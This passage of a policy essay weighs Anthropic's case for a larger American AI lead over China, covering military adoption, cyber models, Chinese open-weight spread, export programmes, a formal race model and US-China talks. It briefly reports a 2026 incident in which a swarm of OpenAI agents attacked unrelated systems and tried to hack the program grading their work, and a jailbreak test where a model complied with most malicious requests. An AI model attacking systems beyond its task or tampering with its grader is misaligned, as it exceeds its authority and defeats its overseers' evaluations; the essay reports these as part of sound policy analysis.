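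Book authors have a stronger complaint than Anthropic in one respect, because their books had copyright protection, which Claude's answers probably lack. Anthropic can reply that a distilled model competes directly with Claude, while Claude doesn't replace any particular book, but many authors would dispute the second claim.

The settlement weakens Anthropic's moral complaint, especially its accusation that Chinese labs "free-ride" on other people's work. It doesn't affect how many months distillation saves them or whether Washington has good reason to stop it. The authors got paid because they could sue Anthropic where it does business, in a court that could enforce their claim. Anthropic would find it much harder to do the same with Moonshot or MiniMax.

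## Would near-parity give Beijing the power the paper predicts?

In Anthropic's second scenario, Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months in 2028. They trailed by about that much in 2026, so there is already some evidence on what near-parity does for China. Anthropic expects near-parity to strengthen China's armed forces, make repression easier in China and elsewhere, and give Beijing influence over countries that depend on Chinese AI.

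The evidence is strongest on cyberattacks and on the spread of Chinese models, which have become popular even with American companies. It is much weaker on whether AI will transform the Chinese army by 2028 or make other countries authoritarian.

### How quickly could the Chinese army use a new model?

Anthropic writes that when a model gains a new ability in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls the model can deploy that ability "in weeks, not years". It says the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is already procuring DeepSeek models for unmanned vehicle swarms and cyber offence.

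Procurement documents support part of this. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA request for a system that would use DeepSeek to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province also asked for a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. Reuters found about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations that mentioned DeepSeek in 2025, according to Taiwan News. The army showed interest quickly, since DeepSeek had become widely known only that January.

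But a request doesn't show that anyone has built the system, and Anthropic goes further than that evidence when it describes DeepSeek models as "deployed" to coordinate swarms. The PLA asked for robot dogs to find and dispose of explosives in November 2024, and IBTimes UK says it is unclear whether anyone supplied them. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, report that PLA experts want to use DeepSeek throughout the chain from sensors to commanders, but that debate continues in China about how useful it is.

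There is firmer evidence that the PLA buys AI in general. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* mentions a study of 2,857 AI-related defence contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. All of them predate DeepSeek's R1, so they are little help in judging how fast the PLA can start using a new model.

Anthropic bases its estimate of weeks on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons now takes only weeks. Jeffrey Ding replies in ChinAI that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. Ukraine is also an unusual case, because its soldiers try out changes in combat and soon learn whether they work, which China's army can't do while it is at peace.

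Ding's main objection is that general-purpose technologies like AI, which have uses across the whole economy, have historically spread slowly. He studied more than ten of them in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* and found that this was true of them all. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics and less through weapons.

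One reason is that organisations have to change how they work. Ding cites three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up sloppy AI-written code, and their main job became setting up and monitoring the AI agents. An army would have to make similar adjustments on a far larger scale.

In a comment on Ding's article, a reader who admired his book objected that he barely considers whether AI could improve massively in a short time by speeding up its own development. Earlier technologies could not be fully used until people redesigned factories and offices around them. AI might do some of that redesign itself, for example by writing the software that connects it to existing equipment. Models have also improved considerably since Ding wrote the article in May.

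The disagreement is mainly about the first step of Anthropic's argument, its forecast of a "country of geniuses in a data center". If AI that capable exists by 2028, the history of electricity is a poor guide to its effects. If progress is slower, China gains less from near-parity than Anthropic fears, and the United States gains less from a lead.

The answer also depends on what an army already has. An army with a working drone-control system could well install a better model in only weeks, but one without such a system needs drones, radios, trained crews and commanders who trust the system. Bauschard (2026) similarly responds to Amodei's warning that AI-driven drones could let China dominate democracies by pointing out in *The Race to What?* that somebody still has to find the minerals, make the components, run the factories and organise the units.

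This may help Anthropic's case as much as it hurts it, because China is good at manufacturing. Amodei argued in 2025 that even if the US and China had equally good AI, China's large industrial base could help it take a commanding lead. He also thought China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses of AI.

### Is China better at adopting technology?

Ding disputes the idea that China would make better use of equally good AI. He points out in ChinAI that China has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. That matters because many businesses get access to AI models through the cloud.

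The figure covers all businesses, so it is weak evidence about an army or a police force, which can adopt technology on orders from above. On the military, Ding cites his own forthcoming paper, which finds that China lags significantly behind the United States in sharing technologies, facilities and staff between the armed forces and industry. He also thinks the American military probably leads the world in using private companies to adopt cloud computing.

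Beijing is clearly trying to do better. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a Chinese concept of "general AI" that emphasises goals such as manufacturing productivity and favours models tailored to particular industries. Anthropic cites the government's AI+ Initiative. Both are evidence of what Beijing wants, whereas Ding's cloud figure measures what Chinese companies have done.

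Anthropic's scenario assumes that the push succeeds by 2028. It might, but Anthropic offers no figures on Chinese adoption to support that assumption.

### Would Beijing get first use of a model like Mythos?

Anthropic's most specific claim about Chinese power is that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it.

Ding concedes in ChinAI that this has some validity. Chinese regulations require companies to report security flaws in network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. If those rules apply to AI labs, a lab whose model found hundreds of flaws might have to report them to the ministry.

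But a study that Ding quotes found that the regulations don't make clear who counts as a provider of network products or how serious a flaw must be before someone has to report it. The study also expressed doubt that the ministry could cope with all the reports, and found that Chinese researchers still contribute to vulnerability disclosures. A model like Mythos Preview would add greatly to the ministry's workload.

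Also, the regulations cover flaws, so they might give the ministry what a model finds but not the model itself. The Party could still ask a Chinese lab for early access, and the lab would find it hard to refuse.

The Chinese lab Z.AI has since come close to Mythos Preview with GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model was also strong at building complete attacks without human help. In one test on Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

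Chinese officials may have had access to GLM-5.3 before its release, but any advantage was brief because Z.AI published the weights. Attackers anywhere can now use the model, and so can defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's scenario focuses on Chinese military hackers, but an open-weight release also helps criminals and China's adversaries.

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report describing an early example. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a freely available Chinese tool that used a DeepSeek model.

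The report also says it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. That is only partly right. In August, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, a lag of about four months. The lag is about six months if counted from February, when Anthropic's employees first had a version of the model.

Near-parity would probably give Beijing strong cyber capabilities soon after the United States had them. Anthropic's estimate of a lag of weeks is plausible because a cyberattack needs little besides software, computers and skilled people. There is no comparable evidence for drones or command systems, and much of the public information about DeepSeek in the Chinese army concerns the army's requests.

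### Would China's AI spread repression?

Anthropic's main example of AI-enabled repression is Xinjiang, a region in north-western China. Anthropic says state security agencies there have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance on a scale that people alone could not manage, and it calls this extensively documented. It also says Chinese exports of such technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent, but it does not name the countries.

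Xinjiang is good evidence of what the Party is willing to do with AI, but weaker evidence that being a few months closer to the frontier matters, because the agencies built their system without frontier models. Anthropic expects frontier models to make surveillance cheaper, more pervasive and more sophisticated.

Even Anthropic's favourable scenario would leave the Party with powerful tools. If Chinese models trailed by 12 to 24 months in 2028, they would be about as good as the best American models of 2026 or 2027. Those can already read and summarise large amounts of text, which is much of what a censor does. A chip shortage might limit surveillance more than weaker models would, because monitoring hundreds of millions of people's messages takes a lot of compute.

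Ding shares the concern about surveillance, but thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. In ChinAI he quotes Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who study how countries govern the internet, on the similar fear that China will make authoritarianism more acceptable abroad by exporting internet infrastructure.

Yoo and Mueller compare this fear to the earlier American belief that the internet would bring democracy. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, so Yoo and Mueller see no reason why a network that gives governments more control should increase digital repression in countries that have not already embraced authoritarianism.

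This answers only part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic says the exports help existing autocrats, and Yoo and Mueller's conclusion doesn't rule that out. AI also differs from cables and routers because it can do some of the work of a censor or an informer. A ruler who lacks the staff to watch everyone might be able to do so with AI.

Open-weight models are a partial test of whether AI carries its maker's politics, because others can modify them. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a company adopting a model also brings in its developers' priorities and assumptions, which may be true if the model is unmodified. But Ding notes that Perplexity, an American AI search company, offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 with the censorship trained out. Similarly, a government that wanted a censored model could adapt an American open-weight one.

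Near-parity would probably make repression cheaper in China and in countries whose governments already practise it, but there is little evidence that it would turn other countries authoritarian.

### How far have Chinese models spread?

In Anthropic's second scenario, Chinese AI gains customers through low prices, especially in poorer countries. By late 2026, it had also gained many customers in the United States. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. In August, 60 percent of OpenRouter's American traffic, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

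OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical, because companies that use only Claude or GPT can buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. But OpenRouter's data also leave out companies that run a downloaded model on their own servers. The House report warns that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models.

The House committees examined three companies that use Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

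Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that one of them powers an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Jones's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026) quotes Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, as calling Qwen "fast and cheap".

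Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and disclosed this only after releasing Composer 2. The third company is the food delivery service DoorDash.

All three told the committees that they choose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, although the committees did not calculate what it costs a company to run an open-weight model itself. Companies can also retrain an open-weight model on their own data. The committees found that no American open-weight model could compete at the price and performance customers wanted.

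The spread of Chinese hardware is harder to judge. Anthropic imagines Huawei and Alibaba data centres across the world in 2028 but doesn't say how many there are now. Huawei would struggle to supply many more soon because a memory shortage limits its chip production. Customers can also use a Chinese model without a Chinese data centre, as Airbnb does.

### Does using Chinese models make a country dependent on China?

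The House committee chairs compare Chinese AI to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress received a warning about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks AI models could be even harder to remove, because developers can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

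One weakness in the comparison is that network equipment needs parts and updates from its maker, while a company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever Beijing does. Airbnb and DoorDash, which use Chinese models, had not paid any Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny.

Beijing would have more influence over future versions. According to the committee chairs, new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A company with products built on Qwen or Kimi might then have to pay more, switch developers or keep using an ageing model.

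At least some companies can move away from Chinese models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing them out because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, had bought Cursor in August. A small business in a poorer country would have fewer alternatives.

The committee chairs also worry about security, but Uren finds the report "a bit handwavy" on specific risks. The report warns that ordinary tests might miss problems in Chinese models, but that could be true of any model. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted and checks model files for tampering.

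Washington has begun to restrict some uses of Chinese models. An order made public in October bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, and the committee chairs want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work. They also propose a national programme to develop American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training. Such models could compete with Qwen and Kimi on price abroad as well as at home. Anthropic's paper doesn't include a similar proposal.

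### What has the American export programme achieved?

Third, Anthropic asks the Trump administration to keep promoting American AI abroad. The administration does this mainly through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order on July 23, 2025. The program invites companies to form groups that can sell a foreign buyer everything needed to use AI.

Each group must offer five layers: hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. It must also name a target country or region and the foreign competitors there. Proposals have a better chance where American involvement could influence a choice between American and Chinese technology.

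The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) says government representatives will present approved packages to buyers. The consortia offering them may also get faster export licence reviews and help obtaining federal loans. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Export-Import Bank, a government lender, launched its own ExportAI initiative on May 21, a week after Anthropic's paper.

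By the June 30 deadline, the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to the US AI export program, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that the Commerce and State Departments were short of staff to do the work.

In November the Commerce Department selected 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* points out that selection brings government support but no export contracts. A second route opened on November 30 for groups that form around a particular deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the customer wants.

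So far, the programme has produced a list of sellers, and it is too early to know how many customers they will win from Chinese suppliers. Before the selection, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government might just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. To judge the programme, officials would have to look for sales where a Chinese offer was a serious alternative.

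A deal with Qatar illustrates the difficulty. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), Qatar may buy tens of billions of dollars of advanced American chips. "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The deal is good for American chip companies, but Qatar is rich, and Anthropic worries most about countries that would choose Chinese AI because it is cheap.

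Washington has also made it harder to export advanced chips to some of the countries where that competition matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending these chips to Indonesia, Brazil and three other countries, unless the buyer is American-owned.

An Indonesian company can therefore rent chips from an American cloud provider more easily than it can buy its own. Anthropic expects Chinese suppliers to win customers partly by letting them run AI on their own premises, so the rule may make Huawei's offer more attractive. The export programme's faster licence reviews could help, but only buyers of its packages would benefit.

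### Are there separate American and Chinese technology stacks?

Anthropic asks Washington to promote American hardware and models together, to deny Chinese AI a foothold abroad. Ding calls the idea of an all-American or all-Chinese technology stack (the layers a product depends on, from chips to applications) "fanciful at best", and much of the evidence from 2026 supports him.

| User | American part | Chinese part |
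|---|---|---|
| Airbnb's support assistant | The company and its US-based servers | Alibaba's Qwen |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | The company and its further training of the model | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 |
| Perplexity | The company and its search service | Kimi K2.5, as an option for subscribers |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | American chips in Southeast Asian data centres | The companies and their flagship models |
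| ByteDance, in reported talks | OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud | The company |
| Chinese military institutions | Nvidia's A100 chips | The institutions |

The ByteDance talks are the most surprising entry. CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* describes a report that Microsoft was nearing a $500 million deal to let ByteDance use OpenAI's models. OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies, but Microsoft has the right to sell OpenAI's technology and doesn't apply the same ban. Microsoft declined to discuss customer negotiations, and the House's China committee asked it for a briefing. The entry on flagship models comes from a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, and the military entry comes from The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research*. Some of the chips in the military entry may predate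 the 2022 controls.

The export programme tries to separate the stacks by excluding Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). But hardware is presumed to be American enough if 51 percent of its value comes from the United States, and companies from countries other than China can join the participating groups. Chinese models may be harder to exclude than Chinese hardware, because an American product can be based on a Chinese model without disclosure, as Composer 2 was at first.

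Customers can combine American and Chinese technology, which complicates the predictions in both of Anthropic's scenarios. If a Brazilian bank runs Qwen on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre, Washington can influence the bank's supply of chips, and Beijing can influence its access to the next version of Qwen. A larger American lead in models might not persuade the bank to switch to an American one if Qwen were already good enough, and near-parity would not necessarily bring Huawei any sales.

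Anthropic was right that near-parity would help cheap Chinese models spread, and it may have underestimated how far they would spread in the United States. The influence it expects Beijing to gain is less certain, because that depends on whether customers come to need new versions of them and whether Huawei can make enough chips to export.

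## Would a larger American lead make AI safer?

Anthropic makes a safety case for an American lead as well as a political one. It thinks a close race pushes companies and governments to skip precautions, while a large lead would let them be more careful and make safety talks with China more productive.

Amodei had made the point more briefly in January. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026), he said restricting chip sales to China would give democracies a "buffer" to build AI more carefully. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises a report from the think tank IFP, also recommends extending the lead to allow more time to manage risks and to give Washington more leverage in negotiations.

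The argument works only if American labs and officials use the extra time to be more careful. It also assumes that the measures used to get the lead don't make China much more hostile or less willing to cooperate.

### A model of the race

The best-known formal version of the argument is older than today's AI companies' rivalry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Precautions slow a team down:

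score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's safety level is also the chance that the AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity:

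value of a rival's success = 1 − enmity

At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, enmity is 0.5, and each team knows the other's capability. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2. The follower can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, which gives it nearly a 40 percent chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, its rival has a 60 percent chance of a success worth only 0.5 to the follower, or 0.3 on average, so the follower does better by cutting safety.

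The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to 0.4. The follower would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth no more to it than staying behind (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). The leader wins with a 60 percent chance of disaster. In general, up to a maximum of 1:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. This is a simplified form of Anthropic's argument. But halving the enmity instead has the same effect. If the lead and the enmity both double, the chance of disaster returns to 60 percent.

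The number of teams and what they know also matter. The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to a case where capabilities vary at random over a range of 1, the same as the range of safety.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
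| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

*Chance of disaster*

Teams act most safely when they have no idea how they compare with their rivals, because they can't tell when cutting corners would help them. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to drop precautions.

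### Does the model help Anthropic or its critics?

Jeffrey Ding cites the model against Anthropic. In ChinAI, he says he isn't convinced a large American lead necessarily produces safer outcomes, and he quotes a passage in which adding teams can make the race safer. But that passage is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead, and it applies only when each team knows its own capability and not its rivals'.

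Even then, with enmity at 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when capabilities vary over a range almost four times as wide as in the table. At that range, the chance of disaster is about 5 percent with either number of teams.

AI labs know a good deal about one another's capabilities because they sell their models and outsiders test them. They know less about unreleased models, but the version in which everyone's capability is known probably fits their situation best. In that version, adding teams always increases the danger, while a larger lead reduces it until the leader is taking every precaution.

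The model better supports Ding's other objection, that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation. If controls widen the lead but also make each side more afraid of the other's success, the added fear can cancel the safety benefit of the larger lead. Anthropic's language suggests that enmity is already high, since the company counts Chinese leadership in AI "among the greatest threats" to a good outcome.

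In the model, the leader's caution depends on the gap to its nearest rival, whatever country that rival is in. Anthropic's nearest rivals are mostly American. If China were two years behind and OpenAI two weeks behind, Anthropic could slow down by only two weeks before losing its lead. It might be more willing to take that time if it feared OpenAI's success less than Beijing's, but the model gives little reason to expect that a lead over China alone would slow anyone down.

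The model also assumes that the leader spends its whole lead on safety. In the model, the leader gains nothing by being further ahead, but a real company can gain customers and investors.

### How careful are Chinese labs?

Anthropic cites three findings to show that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. The first is that only three of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published tests of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. This measures how open the labs are about testing, and some of the other ten may have tested their models and kept the results private, though outsiders have no way to check.

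The second comes from CAISI, which made overtly malicious requests of DeepSeek's R1-0528 using a common jailbreaking technique to get it to ignore its safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. But R1-0528 was almost a year old when Anthropic published its paper, and DeepSeek had already replaced it.

Anthropic's newest evidence is an independent April 2026 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which found that the model failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models. Anthropic gives no percentages for this finding. The result also matters outside China because the American company behind Cursor built a product on K2.5.

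Refusal tests are less informative for open-weight models than for closed ones. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a Chinese lab that trained its model to refuse every dangerous request would still have limited control over how people used it. For these models, the level of capability and the developer's decision whether to publish the weights may matter more than the refusal rate.

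Stronger evidence for Anthropic's concern came in August, when Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3. Anthropic had given only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model of similar strength in cyberattacks.

These findings support the view that American labs are more careful about misuse, but they don't show that a close race causes carelessness. The American models that complied with only 8 percent of CAISI's requests came from companies that compete intensely with one another as well as with DeepSeek. Something else must explain much of the difference, such as what customers and governments demand or how much each company spends on safeguards.

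A longer American lead would therefore probably not make DeepSeek or Moonshot more careful. It would delay when their models became capable of a given kind of harm, which would give defenders more time to prepare. That would be a benefit even if Chinese labs didn't change their behaviour.

### What American labs did with their lead in 2026

American labs were only months ahead of China throughout 2026, but they were ahead, and the most serious safety failure Amodei describes from that year still came from an American lab. In what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program grading their work. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

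Amodei also says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. This has begun at Anthropic and other companies. The leading labs were thus using their best models to go faster, as critics of the paper would expect.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blames domestic competition, calling a few barely regulated companies racing for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He notes that Anthropic is winning that race while preparing to sell shares. A lead over China would leave these incentives in place. Amodei himself said in January that AI was "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain.

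Anthropic also showed restraint. Besides limiting access to Mythos Preview, it began working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have much the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI behave as its developers intend.

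The timing doesn't fit the paper's theory very well, because Amodei called for a slowdown in September, after the American lead had narrowed over the summer. By his own account, faster progress and the OpenAI incident changed his mind. A bigger lead might have made the delay easier, but fear of an accident seems to have done more to cause it.

Washington's conduct is also some evidence against the idea that a close race makes governments reluctant to regulate AI. In June, the administration's export controls took Claude Fable 5 offline, although it had mocked its predecessor for regulating AI too much, as ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* points out. But it was reacting to a specific scare, so the case is weak evidence that it would support general safety rules.

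### Slower, but still ahead

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps. First, every leading company would accept embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The third step is to seek coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent that this is possible and verifiable.

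He ties the second step to the American lead. He writes that democracies need the largest possible lead "to give us the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. NDTV reported that the essay therefore repeats the May paper's requests on chips, smuggling and distillation.

Asking for both a slowdown and a bigger lead is consistent, because a bigger lead would let American labs slow down without falling behind. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If American labs took an extra year while Chinese labs carried on as before, a lead of six to nine months, Chhabra's estimate in July, would become a deficit of three to six months. With a lead of 24 months, the United States would still be a year ahead.

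The sum is too pessimistic if Chinese labs depend on American models and research, because a slower frontier would then slow them too. It also assumes that a year is enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, finds Amodei's optimism frustrating. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he objects that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

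In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went on to outline a law for the most advanced AI. It would require companies to assess risks, test and audit their models and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and to pace frontier development more generally. He still rejects a halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants Washington to pursue safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

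Amodei has long argued that a careful company should be in the lead, because rivals copy the leader's practices. In the November essay, he now concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He is writing about companies, but the same could be true of countries. Each American advance shows Chinese labs what is possible and gives them a new target.

### Would China agree to slow down?

The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* says Amodei's essay proposes four levels of coordination with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He considers agreement on a pause unlikely. The column argues that the lower levels are at risk too, because the essay spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

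The column draws on a newer model of a two-player race, from researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. Amodei's plan tries to prevent this by restricting chips. In the model, Subversion ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. If that is right, convincing Beijing that advanced AI could escape its control would do more than cutting its chip supply. Still, chip controls could affect the result by widening the capability gap, which is one of the model's four parameters.

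Verification is a harder problem. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improvement to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but The New Indian Express notes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect from a distance, and an AI treaty might have to leave out self-improvement for the same reason.

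Chips may offer a way around this if engineers can build in features that report how much and what kind of work the chips are doing. Ding worries that export controls would make this harder. If China had moved to Huawei's chips after years of being denied Nvidia's, it would have little reason to trust monitoring technology designed in America. He acknowledges that the controls might be justified despite this.

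Legal scholar Peter Salib thinks Beijing will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues that Washington should therefore threaten to throttle trade to get an agreement that binds both sides. That requires being willing to lift or forgo a restriction in return. Amodei, by contrast, wants to keep the chip restrictions whatever happens in the talks, which leaves American negotiators with less to offer.

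### The replies from Beijing and Trump

On September 14, two days after Amodei's first essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI globally. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, disguised as concern for global security. Both replies appear in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

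Neither reply addresses Amodei's warning that AI agents could cause enormous damage within a year. But the accusation of containment fairly describes the China measures, which are meant to keep China behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society put the difficulty better than Beijing did when she asked, if Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

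Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay the day after Amodei's. He warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking, and called this a serious risk to China's infrastructure. Anthropic had made almost the same argument in May about what Beijing might do with a model like Mythos.

Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Chen's essay suggests part of the answer. Beijing already treats American capabilities as a threat when the lead is only months, and a two-year lead would probably alarm it more. *Racing to the Precipice* would call that an increase in enmity.

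Trump attacked the essay from the other side, on September 14 calling demands that his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. This is good evidence for one part of Anthropic's argument, because it shows a government refusing precautions for fear of losing its lead. It is less clear that a bigger lead would change his mind, since in November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

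### Talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials first held a dialogue on AI in 2024, under President Biden. The current series began in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a round in the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges during trade consultations as candid and constructive.

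Trump and Xi then met in Washington. They established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which some people compare to the Cold War hotline. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

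A hotline could be useful even between governments that don't trust each other. If runaway American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents broke into other targets, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche gives this example in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

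Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person taking part (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Without a text, it is hard to know what counts as a major operation or whether approving a machine's recommendation would be enough human involvement.

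The Shenzhen meeting also tested whether chip controls destroy cooperation. Three days earlier, Washington had announced its rule on remote access to chips, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. The leaders still promised to cooperate more on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in the same article that Beijing wanted to keep Trump friendly to avoid further controls. So the new rule didn't stop the talks, and it may have given Beijing a reason to continue them. But exchanging views requires much less trust than letting foreigners inspect a data centre, and neither government has agreed to anything like such inspections.

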